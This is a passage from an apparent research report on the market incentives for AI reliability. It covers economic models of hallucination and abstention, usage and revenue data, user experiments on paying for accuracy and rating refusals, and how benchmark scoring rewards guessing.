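Greater coverage shortens the gaps but still leaves some much longer than others. A developer could work on the longest gaps instead, but has no reason to if the test counts every gap equally. In the bridge example, a new support in the middle of either span cuts the average span from 5 metres to 3.3. For the person walking across, the average falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6 if the support goes under the long span, but only to 6.6 if it goes under the short one.

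Uneven reliability matters even more when one large error does much more damage than several small ones. To represent this, Gans subtracts a further multiple of (*σ*²/*q*)² from the user's value. In an example where that multiple is 1, a jagged AI model has 2.5 known points per unit of length, scattered at random, and an even model has 1.2, regularly spaced. The jagged model's average error is slightly lower (0.133 against 0.139), but it makes more large errors.

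A casual user with *q* = 5 would find the two models almost identical, at 0.972 for the jagged one and 0.971 for the even one. A high-stakes user with *q* = 0.25 would lose 0.05 by relying on the jagged model but gain 0.07 with the even one. A developer that considered only casual users would choose the jagged model for a trivial gain and lose the high-stakes user.

Gans suggests that the market may divide into a mass-market product that aims for average capability and a professional one that aims for consistent reliability and calibration. The paper compares products that already exist, so it doesn't show that the professional market is large enough to pay for developing the professional product. Its developer could also have to wait for improvements to earn money, because users who have learned to avoid AI for some kinds of task won't notice that it has become good at them until they try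 again.

### Competing on different kinds of error

A rival's product also affects which errors a developer will pay to remove. Kumar (2025), in *Pricing AI Model Accuracy*, considers two firms whose models make false positives and false negatives. Kumar treats hallucinations as false positives. We can read false negatives as needless abstentions, on questions the model could have answered. Each customer chooses the firm with the lowest total cost,

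**α × FP + (1 − α) × FN + price**

where *FP* and *FN* are the two error rates and *α* is how much the customer minds hallucinations. A hospital might have an *α* close to 1 and a novelist looking for ideas an *α* close to 0. Customers are spread evenly between those extremes.

In one of Kumar's examples, a bold firm hallucinates 20% of the time and abstains needlessly 20% of the time. A cautious firm hallucinates only 10% of the time but abstains needlessly 30% of the time. Kumar's formulas give these results if the bold firm cuts one of its error rates to 15%:

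| Bold firm's choice | Its price | Its market share | Its revenue | Cautious firm's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.100 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Fewer needless abstentions | 0.133 | 53% | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| Fewer hallucinations | 0.083 | 56% | 0.046 | 0.030 |

If the bold firm cuts hallucinations, it wins some customers but loses money, even before paying for the research, because the two products become more alike and the firms have to compete harder on price. Cutting needless abstentions makes the products less alike and lets both firms charge more. The reverse holds for the cautious firm, which would earn 0.071 by cutting its hallucination rate from 10% to 5%. Competition can therefore push one developer towards reliability and another away from it. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly when they could abstain, which looks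 like this sort of specialisation, though there are many other possible explanations.

A big enough improvement changes the result. If we extend the example, the bold firm loses revenue from any cut that leaves its hallucination rate above 5%, half the cautious firm's rate. Below 5%, it gains from the cut because it beats the cautious firm by a wide enough margin on both kinds of error. At zero, it would have the whole market and earn 0.100. A firm that is behind on hallucinations therefore has a reason to attempt a breakthrough but not to make gradual progress.

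The improvements that are profitable for firms differ from those customers would choose. Kumar finds that customers as a group are worse off when a firm improves its stronger side, because prices go up, and better off when it repairs its weaker side.

### When business customers bear the cost of accidents

Many hospitals and law firms buy AI through a company that builds products on a developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar chain, in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of any accidents. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much safety data to train on, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can then train the model further before competing for customers.

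An agency's cost of serving a customer, including accidents, is

**a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β**

where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, makes the provider's general data less useful than the agency's own. Perfect training would bring the cost down to *a*. The remaining term is the part that training can reduce, with *b* setting its size and *β* how quickly it falls.

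The provider pays for none of the accidents but still has some reason to prevent them, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it has to share the gain with them. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the provider charges a flat subscription, it takes into account only 50 cents of each dollar that its safety work saves the agencies. If *ρ* = 1/2 and the agencies also do some training, it then uses a quarter of the data that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Charging by the token, as AI developers usually do, reduces its investment further.

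In this case the chatbots end up just as safe, because the agencies make up the difference. But each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies do no training of their own, any work the provider leaves undone makes the chatbots less safe.

Competition pushes the agencies in the opposite direction. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits that agency but does little for the industry as a whole. With ten agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), an agency gains four times as much from a cut in its accident costs as the industry does. If *β* = 1, the agencies then aim for twice as much effective safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

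That doesn't mean they make their chatbots too safe for the public, since neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes the direct harm accidents do to consumers. With more competitors, each agency also has less business over which to spread the cost of training, so it aims for a lower level of safety, even though that level is further above what would be best for the industry.

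Tsoy finds that if a regulator uses liability merely to shift part of the agencies' existing accident costs to the provider, the provider raises its fees and invests no more than before. Making the provider liable for harm that nobody in the chain had been paying for does increase investment, if training can prevent most of that harm.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The results therefore apply better to a chatbot that gives bad refund advice than to a system that controls a vehicle.

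### Where the models agree and conflict

These models predict that revenue from error-tolerant uses will pay for lower average error rates, because casual users value them too, but will do much less to improve calibration or reduce rare, serious errors. Developers that already lead on reliability and companies that build products for high-stakes customers have a reason to work on those problems. This work should increase with the absolute size of the high-stakes market, unless researchers and chips are so scarce that they go to consumer products first. None of Gans, Kumar and Tsoy includes that scarcity, so their models can't be used to estimate how serious crowding out is.

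Kumar and Tsoy reach different conclusions about competition. In Kumar's model, it discourages a developer that is behind on hallucinations from catching up. In Tsoy's, it makes businesses spend more on safety than they would if they could agree on a common level. Both results could be true, because Kumar's firms sell AI models and Tsoy's businesses buy one. If they are, the companies that adapt models for hospitals may do more to improve reliability than the companies that train them.

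The models also differ in what buyers know. In Kumar's model, customers know each firm's error rates exactly. In Gans's, users know the average but can't see where the errors are, which is why calibration is so valuable to them. Neither model includes the cost of proving that an error rate is low.

Kumar's and Gans's models differ most in how they treat customers who don't yet use AI. In Kumar's model, everyone has to buy from one of two firms, so cutting hallucinations can only move customers between them. In Gans's model, high-stakes users stay away until the product is good enough, so an improvement can bring them in. Even a few new customers would overturn Kumar's result. When the bold firm cut its hallucination rate from 20% to 15%, its revenue fell from 0.050 to 0.046. At the new price, it would break even if the improvement also attracted new customers equal to 4.4% of the existing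 market.

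## Usage and revenue data: how much demand tolerates errors

To apply these economic models to AI companies, we would need to know how much high-stakes customers spend compared with everyone else. Usage figures don't measure this, because most people who use AI pay little or nothing for it. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT, but attributes 80% of Anthropic's business to enterprise clients.

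### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, used automated classifiers to sort a representative sample of messages from consumer accounts. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year, though the number of work messages also grew. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or writing, while programming made up about 4% of messages. The study left out business accounts and companies that build products on OpenAI's models, where programming is probably much more common.

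Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers both chat and the API, through which other software sends requests to the model. Claude classifies the conversations so that Anthropic can publish totals without revealing what any one person wrote. For the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from the two sources during one week in February. Personal use had risen from 35% of chat conversations to 42% since November, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Work, the remainder, stayed at about 46%. Personal matters took up 44% of the newest users' conversations, against 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

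By June 2026, Anthropic was sampling conversations daily from chat and Cowork, a product that carries out office tasks on the user's computer, and sorting them by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. The March report had put coding at 35% of chat conversations, but it counted every task that computer and mathematical occupations perform, many of which don't produce code.

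Not all of this personal use is error-tolerant. Anthropic's June report found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Weekend conversations are less often about business letters, marketing copy and slide decks, and more often about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The average stakes may therefore be higher at weekends.

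In Anthropic's data for November 2025, people worked back and forth with Claude in just over half of chat conversations, whereas most API traffic was automated. Coding's share of API traffic has grown since then. Much of the growth comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software, although the sample exaggerates it somewhat because Claude Code splits one job into many small requests. Customer service is also common, including automated help with payments and bills. Two other uses at least doubled their share between November and February: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and automated trading, in which Claude monitors markets and proposes investments. These uses are close together in the traffic figures, but a trading mistake can lose a great deal of money, while a mistake in sales outreach wastes an email.

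Outsiders can't easily check any of this. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use, and public datasets overrepresent casual conversations. The companies also choose the categories. They have mostly sorted conversations by topic, occupation and output, which don't measure how much harm an error would do.

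### Health questions

Health is the high-stakes use with the best independent evidence. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of US adults, roughly 90 million people, used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

Of all adults, 22% used a chatbot to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. A wrong answer can still mislead these people, but a professional has already looked at the case and may correct the mistake at the next appointment. Other uses came before any doctor was involved. A quarter of adults tried to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone in this last group that there is nothing to worry about, and they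 skip the visit, no doctor has a chance to catch the error.

Low or no cost was a reason 22% of adults gave for using chatbots for health, or about two-thirds of those who used them this way. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because people on high incomes were more likely to use them (48%) than people on low incomes (28%). A free user adds nothing to subscription revenue, and a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever they ask about. Better medical answers would therefore earn the developer more from these people only by persuading them to subscribe or keep subscribing.

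Whether errors drive users away depends on whether they can tell good answers from bad ones. Only 5% of the people who used chatbots for health told Pew that the information was not too helpful or not at all helpful. Either the answers are very good or many people don't notice the bad ones, and the survey doesn't show which. Iyidogan and Ozkes assumed that a user notices every hallucination and leaves. But someone who gets a plausible but wrong explanation of a symptom that later goes away by itself has no reason to notice the error or leave.

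### Who pays

The most detailed revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before a planned stock market listing. Revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It came from metered usage and subscriptions, and none came from advertising. Anthropic took in another $17 billion or slightly less in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

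A small number of customers account for much of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest brought in about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. A quarter of nine months' revenue is about $8.3 billion, so the five largest paid about $1.65 billion each on average. Office workers who don't write code spend much less. Those on Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, spend on average less than $75 a month each, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. At that rate, it would take at least 2.4 million of them to bring in as much over nine months as one of the five largest customers did on average.

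Coding is the only use with a separate revenue figure. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion. Coding's true share is probably higher, because other companies build coding tools on Claude and pay for it through the API. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth.

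OpenAI's 50 million consumer subscribers would bring in roughly $6 billion to $12 billion a year at $10 to $20 a month, based on Willison's figures. The other 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay no consumer subscription, and Willison argues that the product's popularity has been hard to turn into revenue. Willison thinks both companies found their paying market only with agents for coding and other work, and that their higher API prices in April 2026 reflect this.

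Among businesses that spend heavily on AI, the complaints that reach the press are often about price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Rijo notes that one of the few concrete product figures in Anthropic's prospectus is that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The prospectus also lists confident wrong answers among the risks.

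This is weaker evidence of indifference to errors than it seems. A customer who pays by the token also pays for failed attempts, so a more reliable model can lower the cost of a finished task even at the same price per token. Large companies could also afford to pay more. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, according to Fried, and in the third quarter that spending was less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses.

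None of these figures separates out revenue from hospitals, law firms and banks. These institutions buy AI in several ways, including through specialist products whose makers pay for the model, so their spending may be large but not recorded anywhere as spending on medicine or law.

### Why high-stakes questions bring in little money

Revenue from metered usage depends on how much text the model processes, and high-stakes questions can be very short. In the work conversations covered by Anthropic's June report, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. At the same price per token, one conversation about building an app brings in as much revenue as fifteen or more explanations. The actual difference is probably larger, because coding tends to use more expensive models. Claude Code ran 54%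 of its sessions on Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork.

Token use rises with the value of the work, as measured by the wages of people who normally do it. Conversations about the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third. But wages are a poor guide to how much harm an error can do, and token use does not always rise with them. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens.

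The hospital in the earlier example would save $96 on each drug-dose question if the error rate fell from 2% to 1%. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs the hospital 2 cents, ignoring the tokens in the question. To collect even $1 of the $96 through the token price, Anthropic would have to charge $2,000 per million tokens, fifty times as much. No other customer would pay that. A developer that wants to be paid for reliability on short, high-stakes answers needs another way to charge for it, such as a separate contract with the hospital.

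Customers choose better models for more valuable work. In the March report, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points in chat and 2.8 points in the API for each extra $10 in the hourly wage attached to a task. This fits the economic theory of menus, and the stronger response in the API suggests that businesses choose more carefully than individuals. But the pattern doesn't show that customers are paying to avoid errors. A programmer, for example, may pick Opus because the cheaper model can't do the task at all.

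### Sorting the uses

The table sorts the main uses of AI by the quantities that affect the incentive to make it reliable. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Use | Error cost | Verification cost | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems, recipes, travel plans | Usually low | Low | The user |
| Marketing copy and business emails | Usually low | A few minutes of reading | The business |
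| Code | Low before release, sometimes very high after | Low where good tests exist | The business and its customers |
| Automated sales outreach | Low per message | Low per message, but high for thousands | The business and the recipients |
| Customer service | Moderate | High for the customer | Often the customer |
| Automated trading | High | High before the trade | The trader or the investors |
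| Explanations and research reports | Depends on what the reader does next | High if the reader must find the sources | The reader or the reader's clients |
| Health questions without a doctor | From trivial to fatal | High | The person asking |

Writing marketing copy is an error-tolerant use by almost any definition. Answering health questions when no doctor is involved is the clearest example of a use that can't tolerate errors. Customer service may look error-tolerant only because the customer often bears the loss when the AI makes a mistake.

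Coding is harder to classify as tolerant or intolerant of errors, and it matters most because it brings in so much money. A programmer can run a set of tests in minutes, or have the agent run them and revise the code until they pass. Until the software goes into use, most mistakes only take time to fix. But tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for, and the rest reach users. How much harm they do depends on what the software does. Rijo mentions that NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Anthropic would presumably count revenue from that work as coding revenue like any other.

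Agents also change how much people check along the way. According to the June report, someone who writes a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork typically goes through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, each a chance to spot a mistake, while the typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. Kinds of output that leave more decisions to Claude also tend to use more tokens (the correlation is 0.68). So the uses that bring in the most revenue per conversation are often those in which people see the least of the work as it happens.

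It isn't clear that people are delegating more in every setting. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%, but two months later collaborative use of chat was growing again. The growth of agents matters more for revenue. Errors accumulate over long tasks, so a customer who pays for every step has a strong reason to want fewer of them. Coding customers may therefore push hard for reliability even if they can easily check the output.

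### How large is the error-tolerant share?

The June report allows two rough estimates of the share of chat and Cowork conversations that tolerate errors. A narrow classification counts an output only if the user can test it by running it. Only code and technical work qualify, which make up about 17% of conversations. This is too strict, since it excludes poems and recipes. A broad classification counts everything except guidance, assuming that people read a document or an explanation before relying on it and will notice errors. That gives 89%, which is too generous, because some explanations concern symptoms or contracts, where the reader may be unable to spot errors.

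| Classification | What counts as error-tolerant | Share of conversations | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | Only what the user can test by running it | About 17% | At least about 18%, from Claude Code alone |
| Broad | Everything except guidance | About 89% | Unknown |

Most of the gap between 17% and 89% consists of documents, explanations and other text whose stakes depend on what the reader does afterwards. Two people can ask the same question about a drug interaction, one for an exam and one before taking the pills. The conversation Claude classifies doesn't show what the reader does next, so a larger sample would not narrow the range.

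The revenue data do not allow a useful estimate. The 18% is approximate because it treats all Claude Code revenue as coding with good tests. It also dates from February, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown several times over. The broad classification would require subtracting what customers pay for guidance, and there is no figure for that.

The usage studies can't fill the gap either. The Economic Index covers only API traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, but nearly half of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces. Hospitals and banks may well prefer to buy from a cloud company they already use, in which case the Index would understate high-stakes use. Some revenue fits neither classification. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its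 rules. According to Fried, some experts believe that many of them were collecting Claude's answers to train other models, and a competitor's training run might tolerate many errors or very few.

Acemoglu and Linn's theory predicts that research responds to the absolute size of a market, and even a small share of AI revenue from high-stakes uses could be a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. If only 5% of that came from customers for whom an uncaught error would be disastrous, they would be paying $2.3 billion a year, half of Anthropic's total revenue in 2025.

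## Experiments on what users and tests reward

Revenue figures show who pays for AI, but not whether those customers would pay more for fewer errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by showing people different error rates and then asking them to bid real money to use an AI tool.

### What people will pay for fewer errors

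The participants were 577 US adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Each watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams of the kind used in slideshows and project plans. Before each result, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct guess. Some saw it fail once, others three or five times. In some groups the failures all came on the simplest diagrams, and in others on the most complex. Everyone then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

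Participants then moved on to a series of new diagrams. They would earn 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly from their own prompt, but they first had to buy the right to use the tool. They stated the most they would pay, and the computer then drew a random price. If their bid was at least as high as the price, they bought the right at that price. Under this procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, people do best by bidding what the tool is worth to them, because the bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay.

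The last column below shows what the tool would have earned them on average if it had kept failing at the same rate.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| Three | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| Five | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Both drops in the bids are statistically significant, so people pay for accuracy. But the mean bid fell by only 6 cents between the top row and the bottom one, while the expected reward fell by 20. Participants may have lowered all their bids because they doubted their own prompting, but that can't fully explain the difference. If they had expected their prompts to work 60% of the time, bids would have fallen by 12 cents, from 27 to 15.

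Anthis and colleagues also predicted that errors on easy tasks would lower bids more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The mean bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference was no larger among people who had seen several errors. In an exploratory analysis, though, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid 9 cents less than everyone else after five errors on easy tasks.

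Despite this result, buyers may still mind the uneven reliability that Gans's economic model treats as so costly. The failures in the experiment were easy to learn because they all fell at one end of the scale of difficulty, whereas a hospital's problem is with errors that follow no pattern it can see.

The bids are better evidence that ordinary users value accuracy than of how much a company could charge subscribers for it. Participants knew the error rate and could see at once when a diagram was wrong. Subscribers often lack both kinds of information, so they may respond less to accuracy. But a failure cost participants a few dimes at most, and people with more to lose may respond more. The error rates were also far higher than many that matter commercially. If bids kept changing at the same pace, cutting errors from 2% to 1% would add about 0.15 cents to what someone would pay for a 50-cent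 task. Even that small difference could decide which of two equally priced services a customer chooses.

### Answers, hedges and refusals

The tool always drew a diagram, right or wrong, but chatbots can also decline to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 US adults to rate responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Half of the answers were true and half false. One group always got an answer. In the other groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals, either unexplained or with a short reason, for example that the AI had found conflicting information.

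On a five-point satisfaction scale, true answers scored about 3.8, false ones 3.0 and unexplained refusals 1.2. Giving a reason raised the score for refusals to 1.9 when there were only two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that people liked hallucinations more than refusals even though they recognised the hallucinations as less accurate than true answers. But participants saw only a modest difference, rating the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 3.9 for true ones. Someone who thinks an answer is moderately accurate has a good reason to prefer it to no answer.

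Refusing also didn't make the AI more credible, since participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. They were right not to rate them higher, because the refusals had replaced true and false answers in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A model that abstains well withholds mostly wrong answers, so the experiment measured the drawback of abstention without its main benefit.

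A model can also answer but express doubt. In an earlier study that Nahar and colleagues cite, phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model and less reliant on it. That helps only if people become more doubtful of wrong answers than of right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing people a model's uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates for the whole answer lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers by 0.23 standard deviations, and estimates for relations within the answer lowered it by 0.40. Estimates for each token had no significant effect on confidence, but made people agree with the AI more often.

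Participants in all groups were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Some displays lowered confidence overall, but none significantly changed that gap. In Gans's model, high-stakes users gain a lot from knowing where an AI is unreliable. The display results suggest that even if a developer supplied that information, users would gain little from it unless the display helped them decide which answers to check.

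People don't catch every AI error by themselves. Nahar and colleagues describe another experiment in which an AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no way to answer. Participants accepted the made-up answers more than half the time.

### How tests reward guessing

Developers also judge their models by standard tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests help hallucinations persist. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If a person's birthday appears only in one obituary, the model has little basis for telling the right date from 364 wrong ones. When 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they predict that a newly pretrained model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give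 no points for that answer.

Suppose a model is 40% sure of an answer. Under right-or-wrong marking, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A guess then earns 0.4 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If each error costs *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns

**p − (1 − p) × L**

on average. That is more than the zero points for abstaining only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

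| Points lost per error, *L* | Guess only if more than | Average score at 40% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −5.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A novelist looking for ideas loses almost nothing from a bad one, so the model should guess. If a right answer about a dose saved a pharmacist $20 of work and a wrong one cost $20,000, the penalty would be 1,000, and the model should abstain unless it was more than 99.9% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. This matters for dilution because a model that adjusts to the stated penalty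 could guess for the novelist and abstain for the pharmacist, instead of applying the same level of caution to both.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. Among the nine, SWE-bench, a programming test, gives zero to both a faulty repair and an admission that the model can't fix the bug. The exception, WildBench, uses AI graders and a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest that an abstention might get 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" answer containing hallucinations would get 5 or 6.

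The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini, another small OpenAI model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but subtracting just a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini was less accurate because it abstained more often, not because it was less able to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

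They also looked at whether a developer would adopt the method described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the method lowered the accuracy of all four leading models they tried. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated a penalty of one point per error, the method raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer that chose its methods by accuracy alone would have rejected a method that reduces hallucination.

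However, telling a model the penalty does not make it cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better to abstain from every question.

These experiments show what the tests reward, but not how much the tests influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA and scored lower on accuracy as a result. If the tests do lead developers to build models that guess, they do so regardless of who the customers are. A developer that sold only to hospitals would face the same pressure if hospitals chose models by leaderboard rank.

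### Which tests have changed their marking

The clearest change since the preprint is in the rankings published by Artificial Analysis. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, the error-penalising test mentioned earlier, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

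Kalai and colleagues had warned that another hallucination test would not be enough, because developers care more about the main leaderboards. But Artificial Analysis also made AA-Omniscience part of its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by a single overall score. In version 4, accuracy on the test and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of that score, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In version 5.0, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*.

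The new weights still discourage uncertain guesses. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right. If it guesses on ten of the questions it skipped, with a 40% chance of being right on each, its accuracy rises to 54%, but its hallucination rate rises to 67% and it loses about half a point on the index. It gains from the ten guesses only if each is more than about 74% likely to be right, which is close to the threshold that a three-point penalty for a wrong answer would set.

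The equal weights of version 4 had the opposite fault of rewarding abstention too much. This model would have lost points by answering ten more questions correctly, because its abstentions kept its hallucination rate down. The smaller weight in version 5.0 is therefore partly a correction.

Hallucination still has little influence on the overall ranking. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 led on overall intelligence and had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but contrasts this with its result on the score that penalises errors. Avoiding hallucination doesn't necessarily get more weight where errors are expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes* describes what appears to be a finance index, which gives 5% to avoiding fabricated figures or citations and 20% to reasoning.

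Some developers and researchers have gone further than the leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, along with general guidance on when to abstain. A user could state the stakes this way, though people rarely do so in ordinary use.

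Developers can quickly change how readily a model guesses. VentureBeat gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 88%. Two Gemini 4 models later had a rate of 4%, though on a revised version of the test. Google may have been responding to the test's new scoring, to its customers or to something else.

### Would users leave a model that abstains?

Xing expected users to abandon a chatbot that kept admitting ignorance. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues offers some evidence against this. After the 18 questions, participants rated the AI as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. Although participants disliked each refusal, the combined rating did not differ significantly between those who had seen no refusals, two or four.

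This is only a mild test of the prediction. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. It lasted about 17 minutes, and participants had no rival chatbot to switch to. The highest refusal rate was 22%, far below GPT-5-mini's 63% on SimpleQA. A developer could run a much better test by varying how readily its chatbot abstains for randomly chosen subscribers and comparing how many cancel.

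However, among participants with a strong need for definite answers, the AI that never refused scored 0.41 points higher overall than those that did refuse. These participants were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones. Customers who most need the protection of a model that abstains may therefore be the most likely to stop using it.

Even if no users left, their dislike of individual refusals could affect how developers train models. Many developers use human ratings of single responses as a training signal, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this may teach a model to guess. As a rough estimate based on their satisfaction scores, if people rated SimpleQA responses in the same way, o4-mini would average about 3.1 and GPT-5-mini about 2.0. Abstentions score much lower than errors in these ratings, but no lower under right-or-wrong marking.

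How to relieve that pressure depends on why people prefer a guess. Someone who wants gift ideas may know that most suggestions will be poor and sensibly want them anyway, because a bad one does no harm. A model that abstained would serve them worse. Someone who asks about a symptom may want a confident answer because they believe it is almost certainly right. If they are wrong, they need information, such as a published error rate or a warning on doubtful answers.

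Telling users a tool's error rate may not be enough to make them fully account for it. Bidders in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues had seen the tool's exact error rate, yet their bids fell less than a third as much as the expected reward.

The refusal experiment can't distinguish a preference for definite answers from ignorance of the error rate, because participants didn't know that half of the answers were false. A follow-up could tell some participants the error rate, then let everyone choose between a guess and an abstention with money at stake. Disclosure would create demand for more cautious models if the informed group mostly chose abstentions, but would do little if they kept choosing guesses that lost them money. A hospital whose pharmacists kept choosing such guesses would do better to set the level of caution itself than to choose the model they rated most highly.

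## Research spending and publications on reliability

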